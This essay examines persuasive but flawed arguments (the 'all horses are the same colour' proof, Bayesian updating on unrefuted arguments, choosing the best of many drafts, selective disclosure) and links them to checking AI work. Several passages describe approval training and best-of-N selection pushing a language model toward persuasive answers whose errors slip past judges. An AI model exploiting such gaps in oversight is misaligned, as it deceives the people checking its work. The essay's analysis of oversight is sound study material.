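# Persuasive but flawed arguments, and whether obvious or subtle errors matter more for overseeing AI

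## What makes an argument hard to refute, and what counts as a subtle error

A persuasive but flawed argument contains a mistake, but its audience finds it convincing or at least cannot identify the mistake. Logicians have catalogued such arguments since Aristotle, and mathematics teachers collect them as exercises. They now also matter to people who supervise AI, because AI systems write long pieces of reasoning and code that someone has to accept or send back.

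What should a listener believe when a clever person argues for a conclusion that seems false, and the listener cannot say where the argument goes wrong? And when people check an AI system's work, should they worry more about obvious mistakes, such as a wrong sum, or about mistakes that a competent reader would miss? Both answers depend on what a checker, meaning the person or system that decides whether to accept a piece of reasoning, can conclude after looking for a mistake and finding none. The larger the share of relevant mistakes the checker usually catches, the stronger the evidence that reasoning is correct when the checker finds no mistake in it.

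### Validity, soundness and refutation

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that is valid but unsound: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are false. An argument can also be invalid even when its premises and conclusion are all true. For example, all popes live at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. Each statement was true during his papacy, but the same reasoning would prove that the Earth is a basketball, since all basketballs are round and so is the Earth.

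A sound argument cannot have a false conclusion. Someone who knows that the conclusion is false therefore knows, without reading the argument, that a premise is false or a step does not follow, but not which. A flawed argument does not support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

Refuting an argument means showing which premise or step is wrong, which is much harder than declining to believe the conclusion. *Boswell's Life of Johnson, 1763* records a conversation about George Berkeley, the bishop and philosopher who argued that matter does not exist, only minds and what they perceive. Boswell remarked that although they were satisfied the doctrine was not true, nobody could refute it. Samuel Johnson kicked a large stone and said he refuted it thus. A later annotator named Kearney points out that the kick proves people have a sensation of solidity, which Berkeley never denied.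 Johnson had rejected the conclusion without showing that any step of the argument was wrong. Hume described the same situation in *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, where he wrote that Berkeley's arguments "admit of no answer and produce no conviction".

### A subtle error and an obvious one

Mathematics has clearer examples than metaphysics, because everyone can agree afterwards on where the mistake was. *Mathematics for Computer Science* (Meyer, 2009), an MIT textbook, gives the well-known "proof" that all horses are the same colour.

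The proof uses mathematical induction, a method for showing that a statement holds for every whole number from 1 upwards. The prover shows that the statement holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for a number n, it also holds for n + 1. So it holds for 2 because it holds for 1, for 3 because it holds for 2, and so on. Here the statement is that in every set of n horses, all have the same colour.

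For n = 1 this is true, since a single horse has the same colour as itself. Assume it holds for sets of n horses, and take any n + 1 horses, h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, hₙ₊₁. By assumption, the first n horses, h₁ to hₙ, are all the same colour, and so are the last n, h₂ to hₙ₊₁. The first and last horses therefore both have the same colour as the horses in the middle, so all n + 1 horses are the same colour. By induction, all horses are the same colour.

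The argument needs at least one horse that belongs to both groups to establish that the groups are the same colour. The groups have n − 1 horses in common, which is zero when n is 1.

| Size assumed to match (n) | First group | Last group | Horses in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁ | h₂ | none |
| 2 | h₁, h₂ | h₂, h₃ | h₂ |
| 3 | h₁, h₂, h₃ | h₂, h₃, h₄ | h₂, h₃ |

So the step from one horse to two fails. It is the only invalid step out of infinitely many, but all the later ones depend on it. Those later steps are valid inferences from a false premise. If any two horses matched, for example, any three would too, because h₁ would match h₂ and h₂ would match h₃.

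This makes the flaw hard to find by testing typical cases. A reader who tries five horses and a sixth finds four horses in common and nothing wrong. In a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor tells the class that they might not have noticed the error because the proof fails nowhere else. Meyer also blames the notation, because the three dots in "h₁, h₂, …, hₙ₊₁" make it look as if some horses stand between the first and the last.

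Students often say instead that the proof goes wrong by assuming something false, since the statement is false for two or more horses. Meyer warns that this answer would earn no credit in the exam and leaves the reader to work out why. An inductive step is a conditional claim, and the normal way to prove one is to assume its "if" part. The students' objection would also rule out the step from two horses to three, which is valid. A more serious problem is that the objection relies on already knowing that horses come in different colours, so it rejects the conclusion without finding the error in the proof. The students could not use it against a flawed proof of a theorem whose truth was unknown.

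By comparison, a proof that the whole numbers from 1 to 10 add up to 65 might pair them from the two ends: 1 with 10, 2 with 9, and so on. That makes five pairs that each add up to 11, and the last line is 5 × 11 = 65. The method is correct, but 5 × 11 is 55. Most adults will spot the faulty line on a first reading and correct it without changing the rest.

An error is obvious, or gross, if a given checker notices it in an ordinary reading, and subtle if the same checker usually misses it. For most newcomers to induction, the error in the horse proof is subtle and the error in the sum is obvious.

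The absurdity of an argument's conclusion is separate from the subtlety of its error, though older writers described it in similar terms. Aberdein's *Observations on Sick Mathematics* quotes Francis Bacon's distinction between gross and subtle fallacies. A gross fallacy is like a juggler's trick, where the audience cannot tell how it is done but knows that things are not as they seem. A subtle fallacy arouses no suspicion. By Bacon's test the horse proof is gross because nobody believes its conclusion, even though its error is hard to find for most people who look for it.

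Because its conclusion is absurd, the reader knows to keep looking for the error. Meyer sets an exercise with the same fault but a more plausible conclusion, that 2 + 3 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. This closely resembles the correct textbook formula, in which the sum starts from 1. Again a single step fails, the one from n = 0 to n = 1, where the proof adds a 1 to a sum that has no 1 in it. A student who doesn't usually try small numbers could miss the error. Aberdein notes that people accept results that fit their beliefs much more easily, whether or not the justification is good.

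### Subtle for whom

Whether a mistake is subtle depends on how well the listener understands the matter. Aberdein makes this point about Bacon's distinction between gross and subtle fallacies, noting that the same fallacy can be gross for one listener and subtle for another.

Powers (1998), in *Dividing By Zero*, describes first seeing a famous proof that 2 = 1. The proof starts with a = b. Multiplying both sides by a gives a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². Factoring each side gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b), and cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1. Powers knew that something had to be wrong, but he went through the lines carefully and could not find it. Then he substituted 5 for both letters. The factored line became 10 × 0 = 5 × 0, which is true, but the next line became 10 = 5. The error is cancelling (a − b),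 which means dividing by zero because a equals b.

Anyone drilled in the ban on dividing by zero sees this at once. Powers had never heard of the ban and says he learned it from this puzzle. His one recollection can't establish how common this is, but it is an example of an error that was subtle to a careful reader and became obvious to him a few minutes later, once he had tried a number. Trying a number doesn't always expose the flaw in a proof. Any number exposes the flaw in "2 = 1", but in the horse proof only 1 does, and trying 5 leaves the flaw hidden.

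A description of a checker should therefore include the time and tools available. A reviewer who has an hour to skim forty pages counts as a different checker from the same reviewer with a week to read them. A mathematician also counts as a different checker when using a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Such a program would reject the horse proof because the proof doesn't establish that the two groups always have a horse in common.

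Even a patient line-by-line reading would miss some mistakes, because no single line contains them. Aberdein treats many fallacies as ordinary patterns of argument used in the wrong circumstances. For example, an appeal to expert opinion is often reasonable, but it fails when questions about the expert's competence have no good answer. A sound appeal and a flawed one may be worded identically, so the checker needs information that isn't in the text. Other fallacies, such as begging the question (covertly assuming what one sets out to prove), show up only over a longer stretch of argument.

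Whether the arguer means to deceive doesn't affect how hard an argument is to refute or how subtle its error is. Aberdein observes that any fallacy can be a deliberate trick or an innocent mistake, and that someone fooled by it may repeat it in good faith.

A subtle error is not necessarily more harmful than an obvious one. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is easy to see, but it could kill the patient if nobody checks. Some errors even lead to correct results. Aberdein calls these "howlers", a term taken from E. A. Maxwell, who wrote a short book on mathematical fallacies. For example, a schoolchild who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Isaac Newton's argument for the product rule of calculus is a more important example. To find how much a rectangle with sides A and B grows when the sides grow by a and b, Newton compared the rectangle half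 an increment below its size with the rectangle half an increment above, and got aB + bA. Berkeley objected that the calculation should use the whole increments at once, which gives aB + bA + ab. Berkeley was right about the step, but the product rule is correct, and mathematicians still use it, with better proofs.

### Counting what a checker finds

The detection rate is the share of errors that a checker finds. A false alarm is a correct step or answer that the checker marks as wrong. An escaped error is one that remains after checking. Suppose a calculation has 200 steps, 10 of them wrong, and a checker marks 9 steps as wrong, of which 6 are wrong and 3 are correct. The detection rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. There are 3 false alarms and 4 escaped errors.

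A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who marked all 200 steps as wrong would catch every error. False alarms are not rare. Aberdein reports that the logician Wilfrid Hodges and other journal editors keep receiving attempted refutations of Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, a correct proof that no list, even an endless one, can contain every real number. Its conclusion is so far from everyday experience that enthusiastic amateurs take the proof for a fallacy.

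To compute a detection rate, one must know how many errors there were, and nobody knows this for real work. Experimenters therefore use planted errors, which they insert on purpose. By definition, a checker who reads in the ordinary way will miss subtle errors more often than obvious ones. Experiments can measure how wide that gap is for a particular group of checkers, and whether more time or better tools narrow it. Whether most of the missed errors are subtle or obvious also depends on how many of each there were to begin with.

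### Language models, approval and oversight

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first adjust its many internal numbers using a very large body of writing. Then, in training for approval, people or a model standing in for them rate the system's answers, and further adjustments make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This pushes the system towards right answers when the judges can tell them from wrong ones. But an answer containing a mistake that is subtle for the judges can be rated as highly as a correct one, or higher if it reads better, even if the system has no intention to mislead. For some tasks, developers can instead reward results that a program verifies, such as code that passes its tests, but this only helps with errors the tests can detect. Oversight means people checking and correcting an AI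 system's work, with or without help from other AI systems.

### Kinds of evidence

Philosophers have asked what a person may reasonably believe when an argument looks flawless and its conclusion looks false. Their arguments can expose an incoherent policy for deciding what to believe, but they cannot measure how often a coherent one leads people to false conclusions. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance how choosing the most convincing of many arguments can favour a wrong one, and their results are only as good as those assumptions. Controlled experiments measure detection rates and let researchers compare checkers with and without help. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones people and AI systems make unprompted, and volunteers may read differently from professionals with something at stake. Case histories describe real mistakes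 that experts missed. They include only the mistakes that somebody eventually found, so they can prove that expert review sometimes fails but cannot show how often.

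## Philosophical arguments about believing what you cannot refute

Philosophers disagree about how far a listener should shift her beliefs towards a conclusion she cannot refute, and much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about how good she is at finding mistakes.

### A reader whom every side convinced

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019), recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rearranges the accepted history of the ancient Near East. It seemed so obviously right that he could hardly be bothered to look for replies. When he did read them, they seemed so obviously right that he couldn't believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the replies and changed his mind again, and this went on for several more rounds.

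Reading other fringe authors helped him, though reading more of the same dispute had not. They variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. All these accounts seemed practically proven to him, but at most one of the four could be right, so at least three false ones had convinced him. He had not found the flaw in any of them, but he had learned that his own sense of conviction was a very poor guide in ancient history.

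Psychologists call it "learned helplessness" when people fail so often that they stop trying. Alexander stopped trying to judge arguments about ancient history and accepted what professors of archaeology believe. If someone brings him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was quite different, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and ignores convincing arguments only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive ones. For other people he goes much further, arguing that acting on convincing ideas is the wrong strategy for "99% of people, 99% of the time", or at least the last skill anyone should learn, after learning to tell good ideas from bad. He gives no source for the percentages, which seem to be for emphasis. But he is glad that a few people never learn to ignore arguments, because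 only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

### The same point in numbers

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability, called the prior, in light of evidence. Here the evidence is that an argument has convinced the listener. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often this happens when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose a layman hears arguments for 10,000 surprising claims, of which 1% are true. Arguments for true claims convince him 90% of the time, and arguments for false claims convince him 60% of the time. He ends up convinced of 90 of the 100 true claims and 5,940 of the 9,900 false ones. Since only 90 of the 6,030 claims that convinced him are true, finding an argument convincing should raise his confidence in its conclusion from 1% to about 1.5%.

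An expert who hears the same arguments falls for only 5% of the false ones. She is convinced of the same 90 true claims and 495 false ones, so her belief in a claim that convinces her should rise to about 15%, and she should still think it is probably false. Being convinced multiplies her odds by 18 (90% divided by 5%), compared with 1.5 (90% divided by 60%) for the layman. To get past 50% from this starting point, she would have to fall for fewer than about 1 in 110 false arguments.

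Alexander describes the limiting case, in which false arguments sound exactly as convincing as true ones. The multiplier is then 1, so he should keep his prior. But a prior of 1% would stay at 1%, so this doesn't justify denying "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right, as he also says he would. The layman can also learn from arguments that don't convince him. He is unconvinced by 10% of the arguments for true claims and 40% of those for false ones, so an unconvincing argument should lower his belief from 1% to about 0.25%.

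On the same figures, a layman who believes every convincing argument gains 90 true beliefs and 5,940 false ones. Ignoring them all is better unless missing a truth is more than 66 times as bad as accepting a falsehood. Missing a truth could be that bad if the truth is that a bridge is about to fall down and accepting a falsehood would only waste an afternoon on an inspection. So the layman may sensibly investigate a claim, or pay someone else to, while still thinking it false.

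### Being surer of the conclusion than of the premises

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore faced a listener's problem of this kind with Bertrand Russell's case for scepticism. Russell held that people never know for certain such things as that there is a pencil in front of them. In "Four Forms of Scepticism", published in 1959, Moore found that this view rests on four assumptions: a person doesn't know immediately that the pencil exists; its existence doesn't follow logically from anything the person does know immediately; if both are true, belief in the pencil must rest on reasoning by analogy or from past experience; and such reasoning never gives certain knowledge. Moore was less certain of all four than he was that he knew the object was a pencil, so he concluded that it was more reasonable to reject one of them than to accept Russell's conclusion.

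If A implies B, one can infer B from A (*modus ponens*) or "not A" from "not B" (*modus tollens*). A valid argument shows only that its premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true, so the listener has to decide which to give up. *One Man's Modus Ponens* attributes Moore's disagreement with the sceptic to different prior probabilities, since Moore starts out more confident that the pencil exists than that the sceptic's premises are true, and the sceptic does not.

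Moore's reply goes further than Samuel Johnson's kick at the stone because it has a consequence for the premises. If an argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all its premises being true. Suppose a listener gives the conclusion of a four-premise argument a 1% chance of being true. If the argument is valid, the chance that at least one premise is false must be 99% or more. The four premises' individual chances of being false must then add up to at least 99%, so at least one premise must have a chance of about 25% or more of being false. A listener who gives the conclusion 1% while insisting that the argument is valid and each premise is 95% certain has contradicted herself, because four 5% chances add up to only 20%. She must lower her confidence in at least one premise, doubt that the conclusion follows, or take the conclusion more seriously, but she need not know which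 premise is at fault.

In a passage of *Good and Real* quoted in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, Gary Drescher distinguishes countering an argument, by arguing for the opposite conclusion, from invalidating it, by finding the bad step. Moore countered Russell. Drescher says that countering is not enough to resolve a paradox, because the listener already has good arguments on both sides and another one does not explain the conflict. A counter can be enough for someone who only has to decide what to believe.

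### Knowing that an argument misleads

Moore at least suspected a particular assumption, the fourth, as the philosopher Jeremy Fantl notes in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). Fantl is interested in listeners who don't suspect any particular step. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" for someone who has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and cannot point to a flaw. He claims that people can sometimes know that such an argument is misleading.

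Everyone accepts this for trick proofs that 1 = 0 and for Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. Fantl extends it to controversial matters, such as whether vaccines cause autism. He argues that on any controversial question, clever people devise arguments for the side that is in fact wrong, often with methods that an outsider cannot assess. So for almost any controversial truth that a layman knows, there could easily be an argument against it in which he would find no flaw. That possibility alone cannot destroy the layman's knowledge, because if it did, hardly anyone would know that things move. And if he knew all along that such an argument could easily exist, encountering one should not surprise him much, and often should not change his mind.

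Fantl quotes a similar point from the philosopher Tom Kelly, that when a listener fails to find a flaw in an argument, the best explanation may be the listener's own limitations. Intellectual modesty here means being less sure of one's ability to catch a mistake, rather than the usual sense of being less sure of one's opinions.

John Stuart Mill held the opposite view, that a person who cannot refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring either opinion and ought to suspend judgement. Fantl's best example against this is a murderer who discovers somebody else's fingerprints on the weapon. He cannot explain them, and they would persuade most people that he is innocent, but he still knows that he did it. The example works because the murderer's memory is strong evidence, so it helps only people whose own evidence is comparably good. Fantl also argues that there are often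 apparently flawless arguments on both sides of a controversy, so a large share of them must have false conclusions. If each side has the same number, that share is at least half. This is a good reason to give any one of these arguments little weight, including those for one's own side.

Fantl recognizes that difficulty and answers that the listener may be better at judging one kind of evidence than another. He borrows a case from David Christensen in which someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong. Even if she is one of the other 20%, she should become much less confident in her answer. Fantl thinks lack of training can work like the drug. A person who knows no statistics should give little weight to finding a statistical argument flawless, but her lack of training doesn't undermine beliefs she holds on grounds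 she can judge well. Oddly, an amateur can therefore sometimes keep her belief where an expert would have to give hers up. The calculation above shows the same difference, with a multiplier of 1.5 for the layman and 18 for the expert.

In *Let Me Think About It More* (2024), Nathan Ballantyne questions whether being an amateur makes knowledge easier to keep. An amateur might reason that an expert who found no flaw in an argument would have to become less confident, and that amateurs should do as experts do. Fantl answers that an amateur who still knows the conclusion is false may presume that an expert would find the flaw. This seems right as long as she doesn't know what experts have found. Once she learns that a competent and unbiased expert has looked hard and found no flaw, she has the expert's evidence as well as her own, and she should lower her confidence roughly as much as the expert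 does.

Fantl also points out that people tend to find fault with even sound arguments against what they already believe. An apparent flaw in an unwelcome argument is therefore often weak evidence against it, too.

### The dogmatism paradox and the cost of being wrong

If people may ignore arguments they know to be misleading, it seems they may ignore all evidence against anything they know. Gilbert Harman set out this paradox in his book *Thought* (1973) and credited it to Saul Kripke. Suppose I know that a claim is true. Evidence against a true claim is misleading, so I know that any evidence against this claim is misleading, including evidence I have not yet seen. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. Therefore, once I know something, I can decide in advance to disregard all future evidence against it.

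Harman's solution is that new evidence can take away the knowledge on which the decision rested. Suppose a traveller knows from the printed timetable that her train leaves at nine, but the board at the station shows half past nine. She can't dismiss the board on the grounds that she knows the train leaves at nine, because after seeing the board she no longer knows it, even if the board is broken.

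Moore's reply survives this test fairly well because it compares how sure he is of each side. He rejects the sceptic's premises as long as he is surer that the pencil exists, and better support for the premises could reverse that. Suppose a listener is 99% sure that a claim is false. An argument that multiplies the odds of the claim being true by 18 lowers her confidence to about 85%. She still rejects the conclusion and may never find the flaw, but she has taken the argument into account. A second argument of the same strength would leave her thinking the claim about 77% likely to be true, provided the two are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely.

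Fantl's view is more vulnerable to the paradox, because he accepts that someone who knows an argument is misleading should ordinarily be unwilling to let it lower their confidence. He avoids the worst of the paradox by granting that some apparently flawless arguments do destroy knowledge. His rule therefore applies only if the listener still knows the argument is misleading, but someone who wrongly thinks they know this will apply the rule just as confidently.

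*One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that Moore's move can be used to justify fanaticism, and quotes Thomas Nagel on the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Plantinga compares the believer to a man accused of a crime on strong evidence who remembers that he didn't do it. The believer's reasoning has the same structure as that of Fantl's murderer, with faith in place of memory. Nagel points out that this view allows someone whose faith includes a literal six-day creation to regard all the geological evidence as misleading, and he expects that Plantinga would want to avoid this consequence.

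Amateurs who try to refute Cantor's diagonal argument make Moore's move against a correct proof, because they are surer that its conclusion is false than that its steps are right. An absurd-looking conclusion is a poor guide in mathematics generally, as two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers show. If some fraction multiplied by itself gives 2, then some whole number is both even and odd. If some number multiplied by itself gives −1, then that number is not positive, negative or zero. Both results look impossible, but mathematicians give up the assumption in the first case and accept a new kind of number in the second. The first result contradicts what "even" and "odd" mean, whereas the second shows only that the new number is not among the familiar ones. But readers have to understand the subject to see that difference, and those who don't understand it most need a rule.

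Alexander's defence of ignoring arguments has the same drawback. People protect themselves by rejecting beliefs that sound weird, but he notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

### When an argument computes a tiny risk

Sometimes the conclusion of an argument is a number, such as a very small probability of disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number holds only if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. A vertical bar means "given that". Then

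P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the probability that it is sound, and the second is the risk if it is unsound, multiplied by the probability of that.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, she still puts the chance of catastrophe at only one in a thousand. The case where the report is sound then adds just under one in a billion to her overall estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. Her total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and about 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw that nobody has found.

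A one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and retraction catches only some serious mistakes. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, included a derivation of around 30 steps, which put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

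That safety case was flawed. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years, but observers can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, under one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed the flaw, but the conclusion that the collider was safe still held.

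When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, an unknown flaw could mean that the true risk is much higher, but hardly any lower. With a middling probability, the error could just as well go either way. In an earlier post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander explains this with an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. If the model has a bug, the reader is back to whatever she would have believed without it, perhaps 50%. So if she is 99% sure that an argument is sound, it can cut her estimate of a risk by a factor of a hundred at most, whatever number it produces, because in the remaining 1% of cases the risk is about what it was before. By contrast, the chance that Bob wins a lottery with a billion players stays at one in a billion even if someone has rigged the draw, because nothing suggests that they rigged it for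 Bob.

Another worry is that no safety argument could be good enough, since each new one might be flawed too. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments help a great deal. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take reported risks at face value, the one in a billion risk in the example would still rise to about one in ten million.

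The weakest point in the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part to estimate, and they say that few would claim to have much idea of it for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. In their example, the limit is 1,000 expected deaths. If the safety report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They found no argument that it was. But a reader who thinks that particle collisions have no plausible way of destroying the planet could put the figure far lower, and the formula gives no way to show that she is wrong.

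*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts that must decide whether a risky experiment may go ahead. It argues that most of the upper limit on the collider's risk is the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. A judge who cannot follow the physics can still ask how the assessors checked their work and whether anyone independent repeated it.

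### Choosing whom to believe

Alexander solved his problem by trusting professors of archaeology, which was easy because he knew who they were. Alvin Goldman, in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), discusses the harder case of a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and cannot assess what either says. He considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use about the two: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials or what other experts say of them, signs of bias or financial interest, and their past records.

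The novice usually can't judge the arguments directly, but Goldman suggests that she may still notice which expert answers the other's objections and which doesn't. He concedes that a quick, smooth answer may show only skill at debating, so this test is weakest against the kind of opponent who worried Alexander. Additional people who agree with an expert add evidence only to the extent that they reached their view independently. If a hundred people repeat whatever their teacher says, and would have done so whether or not it was true, their agreement adds nothing to the teacher's word.

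An expert's past record is more promising, because a novice can sometimes check a result without understanding how the expert got it. She may not know how an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the day. This works in fields whose predictions come true or fail within a reasonable time, but it helps little with ancient history, metaphysics, or a one-off catastrophe.

The economist Philip Trammell has described another way in which counting how many people agree misleads. People who hear the first argument for an unusual claim and find it weak stop reading. Those who find it strong go on to the next, until nearly everyone who has studied the case in depth believes it. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each persuades 80% of the people who reach it. Of 1,000 people who begin, about 107 accept all ten steps, while nearly nine in ten reject one along the way. The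 107 can still truthfully say that everyone who has worked through the whole argument agrees with it, and that each sceptic got stuck at a step which most people accept.

This filter works the same way on true and false claims, so it gives no reason to think that specialists are wrong. But it does mean we can't infer from their agreement that the argument is strong. A better test would be to have randomly chosen people hear out the whole case, which rarely happens.

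In "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021), C. Thi Nguyen asks how people decide they have thought about something enough. Nobody can check everything, so people stop when the matter feels clear. Nguyen argues that someone who wants to mislead can produce that feeling by offering a system of ideas in which explanations come quickly and everything seems to fit. His main examples are conspiracy theories, which trace every event to one hidden cause, and the simple scores that bureaucracies use in place of messier judgements of value. He recommends treating sudden, effortless clarity as a reason to look again, much as people have learned to be wary of food that manufacturers have made too delicious.

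If Nguyen is right, false arguments could sometimes be more convincing than true ones. Suppose false arguments convince a listener 90% of the time and true ones 70%. Finding an argument convincing should then lower her belief that it is true, from 1% to about 0.8%. But real understanding often feels clear too, so a listener who distrusted every feeling of clarity would reject much of what she has correctly understood. Nguyen describes how the manipulation could work and gives recognisable cases, but doesn't establish how common it is.

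### The rate that reasoning cannot supply

How one should respond to an argument one can't refute depends heavily on how often one is convinced by arguments for false claims. The table varies only that rate, keeping the prior at 1% and the listener's acceptance of arguments for true claims at 90%.

| How often false arguments convince the listener | Belief after a convincing argument |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
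| 60% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Alexander's advice is right in the top row but would be a serious mistake in the bottom row. A listener cannot tell by introspection which row she is in, because the false arguments that still convince her feel the same as the true ones. She can count only the false arguments she later saw through. Alexander got further by reading theories that contradicted each other, but this gave him only a minimum rate for one notorious subject, based on books he had picked himself. Retraction figures do not help much, since they count flawed papers and not the readers who believed them. Measuring the rate requires experiments with arguments whose conclusions are already known to be true or false.

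## Formal models of why a wrong argument can win

How often false arguments convince a listener depends on her skill and on who chooses the arguments she hears. The calculations so far assumed that arguments reach her by chance. In practice, authors choose what to show, and economists and computer scientists have worked out several ways this can let a wrong argument get past a competent checker.

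### Showing only the draft that convinces

The expert in the earlier example was convinced by 5% of false arguments. An author with a false claim could write fifty arguments for it, test them on someone who judges as the expert does, and show the expert only one that convinced that person. Each argument has a 95% chance of failing. If the arguments fail independently, the chance that all fifty fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the author finds a convincing argument about 92% of the time.

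An author with a true claim and fifty drafts also almost always finds one that convinces the expert. Being convinced therefore multiplies her odds that the claim is true by only about 1.08, compared with 18 when she hears a single draft and 1.5 for the layman. The last column of the table shows the probability she should give a claim that started at 1%, if she knows how many drafts the author tried.

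| Drafts tried | False claims that get a convincing argument | Belief after a convincing argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.0% |

A judge would have to fall for only about one false draft in a thousand to keep the most persuasive of fifty from fooling her more than 5% of the time.

Real drafts are rarely independent, because an author tends to reuse the same idea. In the extreme case, the expert rejects every draft on 95% of false claims and accepts every draft on the other 5%, so fifty drafts do no better than one. The author's real success rate is probably between 5% and 92%, and higher when the drafts differ more.

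A wrong argument can win without anyone intending to deceive. A scientist selects for persuasiveness when she drops the explanations that didn't impress her colleagues and publishes the one that did. Developers do the same when they have a language model write fifty answers and keep the one a judge rates highest. Training a model for approval also pushes it toward persuasive answers over many rounds.

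An expert who knows about the fifty drafts can avoid believing the false claim, but she also learns almost nothing about true claims. To learn more, she would have to see the rejected drafts, because on average she would find two or three of the fifty convincing if the claim were false and about 45 if it were true.

### The clever arguer and the evidence left out

An arguer can also choose which facts to present. In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, imagines two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The boxes' owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and omits those that favour box A. He would have argued for box A if its owner had bid more, so his conclusion is evidence only of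 who made the higher bid. Someone who first lists all the signs and then calculates an 85% chance that box B contains the diamond reaches a conclusion that does depend on the boxes.

Everything the clever arguer says may be true, and a listener who cannot inspect the boxes still has to decide what to make of it. Yudkowsky's sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report:

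- If he picked those three flips before seeing the results, each head doubles the odds, and the answer is 89%.
- If he reports three heads, chosen at random, whenever there are at least three, the answer is about 59%. Even a coin that favours tails gives three or more heads in ten flips about 70% of the time.
- If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the answer is 6%.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a listener's scepticism can sometimes lead an informed party to disclose all the evidence. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, explain the two main assumptions. The informed party can say only what is true, though not necessarily the whole truth, and the listener draws conclusions from what the informed party leaves out. Suppose sellers have goods worth anything from 0 to 100, evenly spread, and each seller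 can prove what hers are worth. If nobody proved anything, buyers would pay the average, 50, so every seller with goods worth more than 50 would prove it. Buyers would then pay only 25 for unproven goods, so sellers with goods worth more than 25 would prove it as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers take silence to mean that the goods are worthless.

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a buyer a chart on which one model has the lower projected lifetime cost. The logic of unravelling implies that the buyer should ask why the salesman chose that chart, and assume the worst about anything he could easily have shown but didn't.

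Unravelling stops early if some sellers have no way to prove what their goods are worth, because sellers with poor goods can hide among them. In the example, if half of the sellers have no proof, the price of unproven goods settles at about 41, and sellers who have proof but whose goods are worth less than that keep quiet. Ali and colleagues mention two other obstacles from earlier research: the cost of disclosing and naive listeners. They also study cases in which the informed party gains nothing by revealing everything, such as when a shopper would only invite a higher price by revealing how much she would pay.

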